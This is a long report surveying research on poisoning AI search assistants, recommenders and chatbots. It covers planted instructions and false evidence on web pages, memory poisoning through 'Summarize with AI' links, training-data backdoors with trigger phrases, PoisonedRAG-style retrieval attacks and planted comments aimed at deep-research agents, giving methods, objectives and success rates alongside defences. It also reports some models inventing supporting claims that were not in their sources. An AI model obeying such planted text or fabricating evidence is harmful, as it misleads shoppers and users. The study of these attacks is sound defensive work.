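The instruction could also be on a page other than the product's own. Text on one page could make Bing cite only a chosen news outlet on another page, although this worked in at most 25% of attempts. In 80% of the successful cases, Bing's answer did not mention the page containing the instruction, so a seller could plausibly deny involvement.

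The researchers had to direct the assistants to their website, because their pages ranked too low for ordinary searches to find. In one test without directing them there, the researchers added a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page saying that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory, and both services repeated the claim when asked about it.

Those tests date from early 2024. In February 2026, Yin and colleagues published a much larger study of language-model rankers. They asked each model to choose which of two or four passages was most relevant to a query, then planted an instruction in a passage it had not chosen and asked again. They ran up to 4,096 trials for each combination of model and method. One kind of instruction told the model to choose the passage, and another redefined what counted as relevant. When choosing between two passages, GPT-4.1-mini switched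 to the altered one in 99% to 100% of trials.

Larger models in Google's Gemma 3 family were more vulnerable. In the pairwise test, a direct instruction at the end of a passage succeeded in 16% of trials with the 1-billion-parameter model, 61% with the 4-billion, 96% with the 12-billion and 99% with the 27-billion, probably because models that are better at following instructions also follow planted ones better. The pattern was less regular in the Qwen3 family, where the attack succeeded in 99.9% of trials with the smallest model. Two Flan-T5 models were far more resistant, with an average attack success rate of about 3% across the pairwise and setwise tests. These models have a separate encoder, which processes the input text in both directions before the model generates any output. However, they could not produce a valid ranked list in the listwise test, so they cannot simply replace the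 other models.

Instructions worked far less well against search assistants built on newer models. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested agents running on 13 models with 44 requests for recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology. They mixed planted pages into real Google results. An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer recommended the attacker's product.

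| What the planted pages contained | Average success across 13 models |
| --- | --- |
| A hidden instruction to recommend the product | 0.3% |
| Hidden text presenting false facts about the product | 2.4% |
| A false search snippet for a neutral page | 1.2% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% |
| Three pages of different kinds that agree | 24.8% |
| A supposed authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

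The two studies differ in too many ways to say exactly why the instructions stopped working. Chen and colleagues used newer models, hid the instructions in parts of the page that readers don't see, and let the agents search again. Yin and colleagues only asked models to choose between passages. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to recognise and refuse explicit instructions. If so, a shop that uses an older open model to rank products may still be as exposed as the February results suggest.

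### Claims that look like evidence

The most successful attacks in the table contain false evidence and no instructions. The model uses this evidence when it summarises its sources, as it normally does.

Luo and Chen took the ten pages retrieved for each query and, in the top three, replaced the most prominent real brand with an invented one. They changed nothing else, so genuine praise for a real phone or restaurant now described something that did not exist. The 12 models they tested recommended the invented brand in 13.3% to 73.8% of cases. In 275 checks with unaltered pages, no invented brand appeared.

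The models often added supporting claims that were not in the altered pages. When asked about screen protectors, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro supported an invented brand with such claims, for example that it was frequently recommended in technical communities. A shopper who saw only the answer would think the evidence was stronger than it was.

The attack's success rate varied widely by product category. On average, models recommended the invented brand in 82% of restaurant queries and 60% of food supplement queries, but in only 23% of queries about phones and computers. Luo and Chen also asked six models to name brands without giving them any web pages. The attack worked less often in categories where the models tended to name the same real brands (a correlation of −0.65 across 15 categories). A model that already associates phones with the leading makers has some protection against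 an invented one. Supplements and skincare were among the more vulnerable categories in this test, and Wang Dingtao told the Beijing Youth Daily that makers of health products, physiotherapy devices and cosmetics are among the keenest buyers of GEO.

### Text optimised by algorithm

A seller can also let software search for the most effective wording. An early method, by Kumar and Lakkaraju in 2024, appended a short text *s* to a product's page. If *y* is an answer that puts the product first, the problem is:

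choose *s* to maximise log Pr[*y* | *q*, the product pages, *s*]

Their algorithm needed the model's parameters to work out which changes would help. The resulting text could be gibberish, which a human editor or a simple filter might notice. Later methods produce more natural text, though Yin and colleagues point out that many still need access to the model's internals or a complicated search.

By July 2026, researchers could change a language model's recommendations using readable text and no inside access to the model. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) used one language model to edit a web page and another to answer a shopper's question from it. A third model identified the target's rank in the answer, and the first model then tried again, up to 20 times.

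The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on requests for restaurants, wildlife tours, hotels and vegan pizza, each in a named city. The targets were real businesses that the model had left out of its list or, in one case, ranked third. They saved the pages that the model had found, altered one and kept the rest the same. They had 23 editing techniques, such as adding a visible claim or changing an image's text description.

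The target reached first place in 62 of 124 trials (50%), but in none of the 160 runs with the original pages. When the researchers tried the 62 successful edits in fresh sessions, the target came first 80.5% of the time. The 50% figure is slightly inflated because some trials used only techniques that had already done well. In the trials that used all 23 techniques, the target came first 43.5% of the time. All the trials came from just eight combinations of question and model.

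False claims in the visible text again did better than instructions in the same position, taking the target to first place in 10 of 12 trials compared with 2 of 12. Feedback from earlier attempts may have helped the editing model find claims that worked. In one trial, it began by calling a tour operator the city's best, and the operator received only an honourable mention. It then imitated the evidence for rival operators by adding precise review counts and a ranking on a review platform, and the target rose to second. Repeating the claim across many links made the target disappear from the list again. Using the claim more selectively took the target to first place, and the answer presented the invented figures as facts.

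Caville and colleagues let the attacker lie, so their results do not show how far a seller could get with careful but truthful wording.

### Altered listings in a shop's catalogue

Shops usually control their catalogues more tightly than anyone controls the web, but they often let sellers write descriptions and customers add tags. In *Poison-RAG*, Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025) studied tags in a film recommender with 365 users and 3,079 films. The system converts each film's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. It averages the embeddings of the films a user has watched into a profile, retrieves the films with the closest embeddings and reranks them.

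The attacker wanted to promote obscure films and demote popular ones:

choose tag changes to maximise the average, over all users, of (exposure of obscure films − exposure of popular films)

A film's exposure can be measured as 1/log₂(rank + 1), which gives 1 for first place and 0.5 for third. To choose a tag for a popular film, the attacker multiplies two scores. The first is high if the tag is common among obscure films and rare among popular ones. The second measures how well the tag suits the film, because a poor match would look odd.

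The attack demoted popular films but failed to promote obscure ones. When the catalogue included descriptions and tags generated with a language model's help, altering one tag per film cut the hit rate for popular films from 37.5% to 19.8%. The hit rate for obscure films also fell, from 9.1% to 4.5%, although the attack was meant to raise it. Using a badly chosen tag to move a film away from people who would like it is probably easier than using a good one to move it towards them. This attack would therefore be more useful against a rival than for promoting an obscure monitor, provided the shop lets outsiders edit the rival's tags. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, also concludes that carefully designed changes to item text can alter recommendations.

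The April 2026 study *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* describes an attack that combines altered titles with fake accounts. To guess the platform's hidden instructions, the attacker has a language model propose candidates, test how well each predicts users' next choices, and combine and vary the best ones. The attacker then trains a small substitute for the platform's model and rewrites the target's title in the style of items the substitute often recommends.

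On Amazon beauty products, the attack raised the share of users who had a target in their top ten from 0.0105% to 0.0405%. In a dataset of about 40,000 users, that is an increase from roughly 4 people to 16, and it took about 800 fake accounts. On book data from Goodreads, the targets never reached anyone's top ten.

### What makes an attack more likely to work

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of attack, but the studies differ on which models are safe. The two June 2026 studies have four models in common, and in both, the researchers replaced or altered the first three search results.

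| Model | Three fake pages that agree (Chen and colleagues) | Brand name replaced in three real pages (Luo and Chen) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.3% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.7% | 13.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model in Chen and colleagues' test but among the more vulnerable in Luo and Chen's. Part of the reason may be that Chen and colleagues observed it flagging the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answering from the remaining ones, whereas real pages with one name replaced contain little to flag. Luo and Chen also tried replacing whole pages with invented reviews, which made the attack stronger against every one of the 12 models except Claude Sonnet 4.6. A buyer who relied on only one column of the table could easily choose the wrong assistant.

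A model's size doesn't reliably predict how vulnerable it is. Luo and Chen's attack succeeded three times as often with Gemini 3.1 Pro as with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. But in Chen and colleagues' study, the cheaper models in the Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families were generally more vulnerable, and the researchers warn that customers who choose cheaper models could unknowingly get less safe ones. Attacks on GPT-5.4-mini succeeded only 0.8% of the time in the main test, but when asked which add-on to install for an AI agent, it recommended an invented one in 17 of 18 cases. It seems to rely more on what it learned in training than on searching, which would not help with products too new to be in its training data.

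A seller may not need to know which model the shopper uses, because edits developed on one model can work on another. In Caville and colleagues' tests on the pizza question, edits developed against Sonnet always took the target to first place on Haiku, but edits developed against Haiku did so on Sonnet only 17.5% of the time.

Planting several different pages works better than planting copies of one page. With Gemini 3 Flash, Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded 39% of the time with one planted page, 55% with two different pages that agreed and 77% with three. Repeating the same institutional page made almost no difference. The insider in the CCTV demonstration likewise advised planting many varied articles so that the AI could cross-check them. Luo and Chen's attack was usually weaker when they inserted a paragraph about the invented brand but left the real brands on the page.

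The evidence on position is mixed. Luo and Chen found that a single altered page at the top of the results led the two most vulnerable models to recommend the invented brand 27% of the time. When the page was in second to tenth place, the rate across six models was 1–4%. Chen and colleagues moved a group of three planted pages up and down the list and found no significant effect. Perhaps a planted page needs the top position only when no other page supports it, but the two teams also used different models. Planted instructions can work better at the end than at the beginning. Nestaas and colleagues' instructions for promoting other pages worked best on the last page that Bing read, and 14 of the 15 models in Yin and colleagues' reranking test did worse when the instruction came at the end of a passage.

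Text on a page can change a recommendation only if it reaches the model. The software that extracts a page's text discards some of it. Caville and colleagues looked at 110 captured pages and found metadata in 101 and image descriptions in 96, but no HTML comments, so an instruction hidden in a comment might well have been lost. An assistant that reads only snippets will miss anything further down the page. Text that works when researchers give it directly to a model may also fail to get through retrieval and reranking, according to work that Caville and colleagues cite but did not test themselves. Wang Sheng of People's Daily Online told the Beijing Youth Daily that AI companies clean, sort and weight the pages they collect, so a low-quality promotional article may have no effect even if they collect it.

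### Where honest optimisation ends

The 2024 paper that introduced the term generative engine optimisation (GEO) was about making content more visible in AI answers, much as search engine optimisation (SEO) does for search results. A manufacturer that publishes the accuracy and cuff sizes of its blood pressure monitor in a clear table is doing GEO, which also helps shoppers. Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2026) distinguishes this benign form from "poisoning", which floods the internet with false information to create a false appearance of agreement.

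Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor quoted by the Beijing Youth Daily, thinks the boundary is clear and depends only on whether the information is untrue. Fu blames the small number of cases on inexperience among vendors and officials, not on vague rules. By Fu's test, an invented award is as bad as an invented fault in a rival's product. The Apollo-9 clearly fails this test. The test also applies to an obscure liquor brand that used small websites to claim a higher overall score than the famous Moutai and Wuliangye, and then appeared in several assistants' top tens.

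Nestaas and colleagues are less sure that anyone can distinguish manipulation from ordinary search engine optimisation (SEO). They point out that a page advertising "the best and cheapest smartphones" matches what shoppers type, as SEO encourages, and that models also favour text that closely matches the question. To decide whether such a page is manipulative, someone would have to check whether its phones are the best and cheapest.

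Truth is a good first test, but it misses two kinds of manipulation. A planted instruction need not contain any false statement, because a command is neither true nor false. And a seller could publish accurate praise on three websites that appear unrelated. Each page would pass Fu's test, but together they would give a false impression of independent agreement, which is what worked so well in Chen and colleagues' experiment. A workable rule would also have to cover sellers who hide who is speaking, or who write text for the model and conceal it from human readers.

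Even a clear rule would be hard to enforce. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology told the Beijing Youth Daily that a single planted article may look like ordinary promotion until someone compares it with the other planted articles. AI answers also change from day to day, so the evidence may be gone by the time an investigator looks. China's internet regulator has nevertheless made AI data poisoning a priority in a 2026 enforcement campaign.

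### When every seller does it

If planted text works, a seller's competitors have a reason to use it too. Nestaas and colleagues gave Bing and Perplexity four competing products and varied how many of their pages carried a planted instruction. A seller gained by adding one no matter how many rivals already had. But when all the sellers did so, their products received fewer recommendations than when none did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best move leaves everyone worse off. Claude 3 Opus, one of the models behind Perplexity, often declined to recommend anything when several pages carried instructions.

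In their harshest test, Yin and colleagues planted instructions in every irrelevant candidate document and left the relevant ones alone. The average score on a standard 0-to-1 measure of the quality of the top ten search results fell from 0.66 to 0.29. The keyword search that supplied the candidates scored 0.51, so under attack, reranking with the language model gave worse results than not reranking at all. The researchers call these conditions unrealistic, since one attacker could hardly edit every irrelevant page, though many separate sellers might come closer to them.

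Competition can also cancel out the gains from gentler methods. C-SEO Bench, a 2025 study cited by Caville and colleagues, found that the advantage one content provider gets from optimising may not last when several do it at once. Sellers who compete by publishing accurate specifications would at least give the assistant better material, but competing with paid articles is a pure loss. If ten makers of blood-pressure monitors each paid CNY3,600 a quarter for the same keyword, they would spend a total of CNY144,000 a year, and only one could be named first.

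## How can a hidden instruction bias an assistant's later recommendations?

A misleading web page affects a recommendation only if the assistant retrieves it while answering. Many assistants also have a memory, which stores notes that carry over between conversations. A seller who gets a false note into that memory, an attack called memory poisoning, can influence recommendations weeks later, even when the seller's page doesn't appear in the search results.

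### How assistants store and reuse memories

An assistant's memory may hold the user's preferences, details of past projects and standing instructions, such as always answering formally. In ChatGPT and some other assistants, the language model saves a note during the conversation by calling a software tool. In other systems, a separate program reads the conversation and extracts what looks useful. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways notes get into later conversations. The software can copy all the notes into the model's context, pick the ones whose embeddings are closest to the new question, or have another language model choose.

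Users seldom ask for the memories that an assistant saves about them. Dash (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar share, 95% of 7,051 memory updates, although OpenAI's help page at the time assured users that they controlled what ChatGPT remembered. Users who did not request the genuine memories are unlikely to notice another one planted by a hidden instruction.

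Unlike a one-off prompt injection, which loses its effect when the conversation ends, a planted memory persists and can affect answers to questions the attacker never saw. It is also hard to trace, because the system may have paraphrased the original text and kept no record of its source. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that saving and retrieving notes more readily makes an agent better at long tasks but easier to poison.

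### The "Summarize with AI" buttons

In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported that companies were trying to poison assistants' memories. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained the request the visitor expected, for a summary of the page, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Most major assistants accept prompts through links, so one click was enough. Some of the links arrived by email.

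The researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Many prompts were only requests that the assistant cite the company in future, while the most aggressive were attempts to make it store whole passages of marketing copy.

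Microsoft traced the trend to ready-made tools that make this easy, such as CiteMET, a free code package for adding the buttons to a website. The Decoder's *Some Summarize with AI buttons are secretly injecting ads* names a second tool, AI Share URL Creator, which generates the links. Their makers advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

The 50 prompts are evidence of attempts, but Microsoft does not say how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the entry, or whether any recommendation or purchase changed. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who signs a large contract with a promoted supplier, are hypothetical. Microsoft also says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases previously reported behaviour no longer occurred. *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an AI-generated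 entry in the OECD's incident database, overstates this evidence by putting the number of companies at over 50 and classifying the attempts as harm that has already happened.

Microsoft says its Copilot assistant filters out known injection patterns, separates users' instructions from outside content and lets users see and control their saved memories. The company also monitors for new attacks and advises users to check where AI links lead and delete memories they don't recognise. Security teams can search email and chat for AI links that contain words like "remember" or "trusted source", but a company planting such a prompt could avoid detection by rephrasing it. Microsoft gives no test results for these measures.

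### How often a planted memory changes an answer

Laboratory experiments fill part of this gap. A planted memory has to get through three stages, so its overall success rate is:

Pr[saved] × Pr[retrieved later, given that it was saved] × Pr[influences the answer, given that it was retrieved]

Pulipaka and colleagues measured all three. They hid instructions in news articles, legal filings and other documents, with the aim of making an assistant save a false fact about its user, such as a preference for a certain brand. One language model wrote the instructions and improved them using another's criticism. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 99.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. When the user later raised a related subject, the system retrieved GPT-5.5's planted memory 92% of the time, and the memory then influenced 54% of conversations. Multiplying these gives:

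0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50

Across six models, the measured overall rate was between 41% and 74% for related questions and at most 1% for unrelated ones. A false preference for one brand of blood-pressure monitor would therefore have little effect on a request for a recipe, but the seller only needs it to work when the user asks about monitors.

Wording made a large difference. A cruder attack, which put the false fact in a fake user review, worked in 4% of cases with GPT-5.5, 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers also tried 25 of their optimised attacks on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each site. They had chosen attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so this confirms that real products were vulnerable but does not show how often such attacks typically succeed.

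Malicious messages are particularly hard to detect when they make polite requests or state false facts. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent false information to office assistants in emails and calendar invitations. The assistants saved it about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time. A GPT model asked to look for prompt injection flagged 85% of the messages that gave orders but only 6% of those that made polite requests or stated false facts.

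Plain false statements can also do a lot of damage. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added 360 of them to a memory system that Karunanidhi's own company makes, where they made up 1.2% of the contents. The system then correctly answered 30% of questions about past conversations, down from 85%. A false statement, such as one giving the wrong number of playlists, can look just like a true one. The system's screening software rejected none of the 360, though it caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test.

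### How long the effect lasts

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one piece of text in an agent's first task and followed its effects over up to 60 tasks, using five memory systems. The tasks involved office work, travel, banking and messaging, but not product recommendations. In sequences of similar tasks, a simple planted text led the agent to do what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. When a language model tailored the text to each system, the range was 9% to 46%.

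The planted text also spread. When an agent acted on it, the record of that task could become a new memory containing the same instruction. Several such entries may make the instruction look like an established habit, and deleting the first one would leave the others in place.

In longer sequences that mixed different kinds of work, the effect faded in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, it still influenced about 15% of tasks after more than 30 sessions, probably because Letta supplies a core set of memories in every session. But when Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the attack on Letta failed completely, and the other systems followed the planted instruction in only 2% to 5% of later tasks. A long-standing user's assistant may therefore be harder to poison than a new one. Even so, with a system called Memora, the attacker succeeded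 at least once in 45% of these runs.

### Recommenders built from many agents

Some experimental recommenders give each user and item a language-model agent with its own memory. In one called AgentCF, a user's agent compares two films and updates its notes on the user's taste, while each film's agent rewrites that film's description. A false description of one film can spread to a user's memory and from there to the descriptions of other films.

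*Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how planted ideas spread between agents, using 100 users from MovieLens-100K. The researchers controlled a quarter of the user agents and a quarter of the film agents, and had them spread obscure ideas, such as an interest in Letterist cinema. The share of honest agents with the planted idea in their memory rose quickly and then levelled off. More film agents picked up the idea when each user agent dealt with more films at a time, or when the same users shared a smaller catalogue. Neither change had a consistent effect on user agents.

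It is a strong assumption that an attacker controls a quarter of all agents, and some fake-profile attacks need a far smaller share. Hu and colleagues also counted contaminated memories, which may not change the recommendations. *DrunkAgent* (2025) describes a more practical attack, in which a seller changes only the description of the item it wants to promote. It reports that such descriptions can corrupt agents' memories even when the attacker cannot see inside the system.

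### Controlling what enters memory

*The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act when a system writes a memory, retrieves it or uses it. The simplest defence at the writing stage is to ask the user before saving anything. This might be less annoying than it sounds, since Dash's figures work out to only about 26 memories per person. But none of these experiments tested it with real people, and a user who wanted the summary might approve the rest without reading it.

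Automatic checks have had mixed results. Torres and colleagues had a language model score each possible memory on a checklist that included its source and potential for harm. With three of their four models, the share of malicious entries saved fell to 15%. The fourth, the small Llama 3.1 8B, still saved 77%. A second check at retrieval brought the attack's overall success rate below 12% for the first three models and to 20% for Llama, with little loss of usefulness. The attackers in this test did not know about the defence.

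Pulipaka and colleagues tested a defence that added optimised instructions telling models not to save memories from documents. With Kimi K2.6, it reduced the share of false memories saved from 95% to 6%, but an adaptive attack raised the share to 65%. The same defence held up almost perfectly with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Recording where each memory came from

A false statement can look like a true one, so a system may do better to record where each memory came from than to judge its content. *SMSR* (2026) proves that no fixed filter can guarantee protection by judging the content of retrieved memories alone, because a sufficiently persistent attacker can always find wording that passes. A guarantee therefore needs information recorded when the system saves the memory. But as *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out, even a cryptographic signature proves only which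 component wrote an entry, and the entry may still be false.

One way to use the source is to rank memories from outside lower. In the system Karunanidhi tested, a memory's score included:

*w*ₛ × similarity to the question + *w*ₜ × trust

Trust was 0.7 for the user's own statements and 0 for outside content. An outside memory therefore outranked a user's statement if its similarity was higher by more than 0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ. With the default weights, this margin was 0.7 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.175. The planted sentences were phrased like the questions and had a similarity advantage of 0.32, so the defence had almost no effect.

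Changing the weights widened the margin to 0.54 and raised accuracy under attack from 30% to 47.5%. But when the correct answers came from outside sources, the new weights cut accuracy from 86% to 4%. This would be a serious problem for a shopping assistant, which gets most of its product information from outside sources. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved material can come from untrusted sources, but has not tested this.

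In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) compared showing the model source labels with having software enforce rules based on those labels. A simulated office assistant read documents containing simple planted entries, such as a false payment account. Under the enforced rules, the assistant could not act on outside information until the user confirmed it. The simulated user wrongly approved one in ten planted entries.

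| Model | Attack success with no defence | Labels shown to the model | Rules enforced by software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Even when nobody was attacking, the rules reduced the share of requests that the assistant completed correctly without involving the user, from between 89% and 100% to 86% for every model. Each genuine fact from outside required one exchange with the user, who in this simulation always knew the right answer. If the user approved half of the planted entries, attacks on Llama succeeded 15% of the time.

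The last column probably overstates how well such rules would protect a shopper. The rules block actions such as payments, but a recommendation is more like a draft. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 had only entries labelled as untrusted to rely on, it never acted on them, but it used them in 74 of 156 drafts. Motwani also assumes that attackers cannot write the user's own messages, but a "Summarize with AI" link lets them do so. A platform that does not treat text from a link as outside content would label the planted entry as the user's own statement.

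### Deleting memories and letting them expire

Letting users inspect and delete memories helps only if they can recognise a planted one. Recording each memory's source makes it possible to remove everything that came from a bad page. When Motwani withdrew all the malicious documents at the end of each run, undefended assistants still had between 67% and 93% of the planted entries they had saved, while assistants with source labels had none.

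The system must also stop using information that the user or the software has withdrawn. Many memory systems mark an outdated entry as invalid but keep it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five systems an old policy that allowed a harmful action and a new one that banned it. Two, Graphiti and a version of Mem0 with one default setting changed, returned the old policy every time and ranked it above the new one. Agents then took the harmful action in 43% of trials. Filtering out invalid entries at retrieval reduced this to zero in 1,620 trials. The study used outdated company policies rather than planted entries, and a consumer assistant's delete button may work differently. Its maker should still test that deleted memories do not come back.

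Expiry limits how long a planted entry can stay in memory before the user asks a relevant question. Motwani set entries labelled as coming from outside to expire after 20 sessions unless the user had confirmed them, but this also removed some genuine facts. Applying expiry only to text copied word for word from outside made no difference, because the model's own notes about that text remained. Expiry is also a weak defence against a website the user visits every week, since each click on its button could plant the entry again.

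## How do attackers get chatbots and AI search to repeat false information?

Planted text can change a chatbot's answers to factual questions as well as its recommendations. The attacker may want people to call a fake customer-service number, buy from a fraudulent shop, distrust a vaccine or accept a government's account of a war.

Attackers can get a false statement into an answer in two ways. They can publish it where developers collect training data, so that the model learns it, or where a search will find it when someone asks a relevant question.

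Planting false information in pages that a chatbot retrieves is faster than planting it in training data, because the attacker does not have to wait for a developer to train a new model. Failed attempts are also easier to correct. A fraudster who wants chatbots to give out a fake support number for a maker of blood-pressure monitors can post the number on a forum page that searches already return, ask a chatbot for it once the search engine has picked up the change, and reword the post if the attempt failed. A number planted in training data would also have to get past the developer's filters. In medicine, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes hidden instructions in retrieved documents as a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for many tools already in use.

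False information is harder to trace and remove when attackers plant it in training data than when they plant it on a page the chatbot retrieves. A retrieved page often appears as a link in the answer, and its host can delete it, but a model gives no source for a falsehood it learned in training. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) warns journalists about this missing source, because they cannot check a claim whose origin has disappeared.

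Both methods work best on subjects with little accurate information, because a search may return only the planted page and no accurate pages that contradict it. Researchers call this lack of sources a data void.

### How many poisoned documents a model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison because they learn from so much text.

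Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, counting variations and repeats. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and their training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after the trigger, in this case writing gibberish.

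With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it did not work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, while the largest model's training data contained 260 billion:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

Controlling 0.1% of the same data would have taken about 155,000 documents of that length.

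Other backdoors followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German after a trigger. They also used fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training, to make two finished assistants obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. In the fine-tuning tests, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. But further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive all the later training that turns a raw model into a public chatbot.

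Souly and colleagues' result with 250 poisoned documents involved a made-up trigger phrase, and it does not show that 250 web pages are enough to make a chatbot repeat a lie. The trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so no clean document teaches the model to respond to it differently, whereas many accurate documents about vaccines would contradict a false claim about them. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents.

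Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested false statements without a trigger. They had a language model write articles containing misinformation about selected medical topics, then replaced some of the ordinary text in The Pile, a public collection of training text, with these articles. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on the altered data and asked medical reviewers to judge the output without knowing which model had produced it.

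In one test, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, and harmful output rose by 4.8%. The attack took 2,000 articles, which cost about $5 to generate. The poisoned models still did about as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that relied on those scores would not notice the problem. Checking the models' output against a database of established medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

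That is more than twice as many poisoned tokens as in the gibberish experiment, and the effect was much weaker. The models were also small by current standards. The risk probably differs between topics. According to the study's supplementary data, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most frequent medical terms in The Pile, while names of particular medicines are among the rarest. A lie about an uncommon medicine would therefore have fewer accurate passages to compete with.

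### Planting a text that the system will retrieve

A planted text can influence an answer through retrieval only if the system selects it and the model then relies on it. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) designed a separate part of the text for each step.

One part of the attacker's text is a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer. A language model writes the passage, and the attacker's software checks whether a model that reads only this passage gives the false answer. If it doesn't, the language model writes another version. The other part makes the text resemble the question, so the retrieval system ranks it highly. An attacker who knows nothing about the retrieval system can copy the question itself, since no other text is more similar to it.

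Write *W* for the genuine texts in the database, *P* for the planted ones and *k* for the number of texts the system retrieves. The attacker's problem is to:

choose *P* to maximise the share of target questions *q* for which *M*(*q*, the *k* texts in *W* and *P* most similar to *q*) gives the attacker's answer

Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each question in three databases containing between 2.7 million and 8.8 million genuine texts. Each planted text combined a copy of the question with a false passage. They tested 100 questions per database, all with short factual answers. The system gave the false answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions when it used Google's PaLM 2, and to 97%, 93% and 92% when it used GPT-4. On the first database, the false passage alone succeeded 69% of the time and the copied question alone 3%, compared with 97% for the two together.

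The attack was less impressive than the millions of genuine texts suggest, because the system retrieved only five texts per question and the attacker had planted five. About 96% of the texts it retrieved from the first database were the attacker's, so genuine texts that might have contradicted them rarely reached the model. Both models are also several generations old. But a later attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) needs only one planted text per question and did better than earlier attacks in the same tests, so an attacker doesn't have to fill the context with planted texts.

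These experiments assume that the attacker can add text to the database, which is realistic for a company wiki that any employee can edit or a database built from Wikipedia. On the open web, the attacker has to get a page into the search results, where other people are competing for the same places.

### A short comment on a popular page

An attacker can avoid competing for search rankings by adding a comment to a page that already ranks well. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tested this on deep-research agents, which answer a question by running many searches and writing a cited report.

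An attacker cannot predict what an agent will search for, but many of its searches lead to the same pages. Researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were on sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. One agent retrieved the same YouTube page for all 11 versions of a question about vacuum cleaners.

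For each topic, the researchers chose the user-written page that came up most often. Their software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words praising an invented business or product to the page's snippet before the agent received it. The researchers posted nothing online. In the results below, the overall success rate is the first percentage multiplied by the second.

| Agent | Altered page returned | Product named, if the page was returned | Product named overall |
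| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

One short comment was enough for the attack to work on roughly a fifth to a third of all questions, including those where the search missed the altered page.

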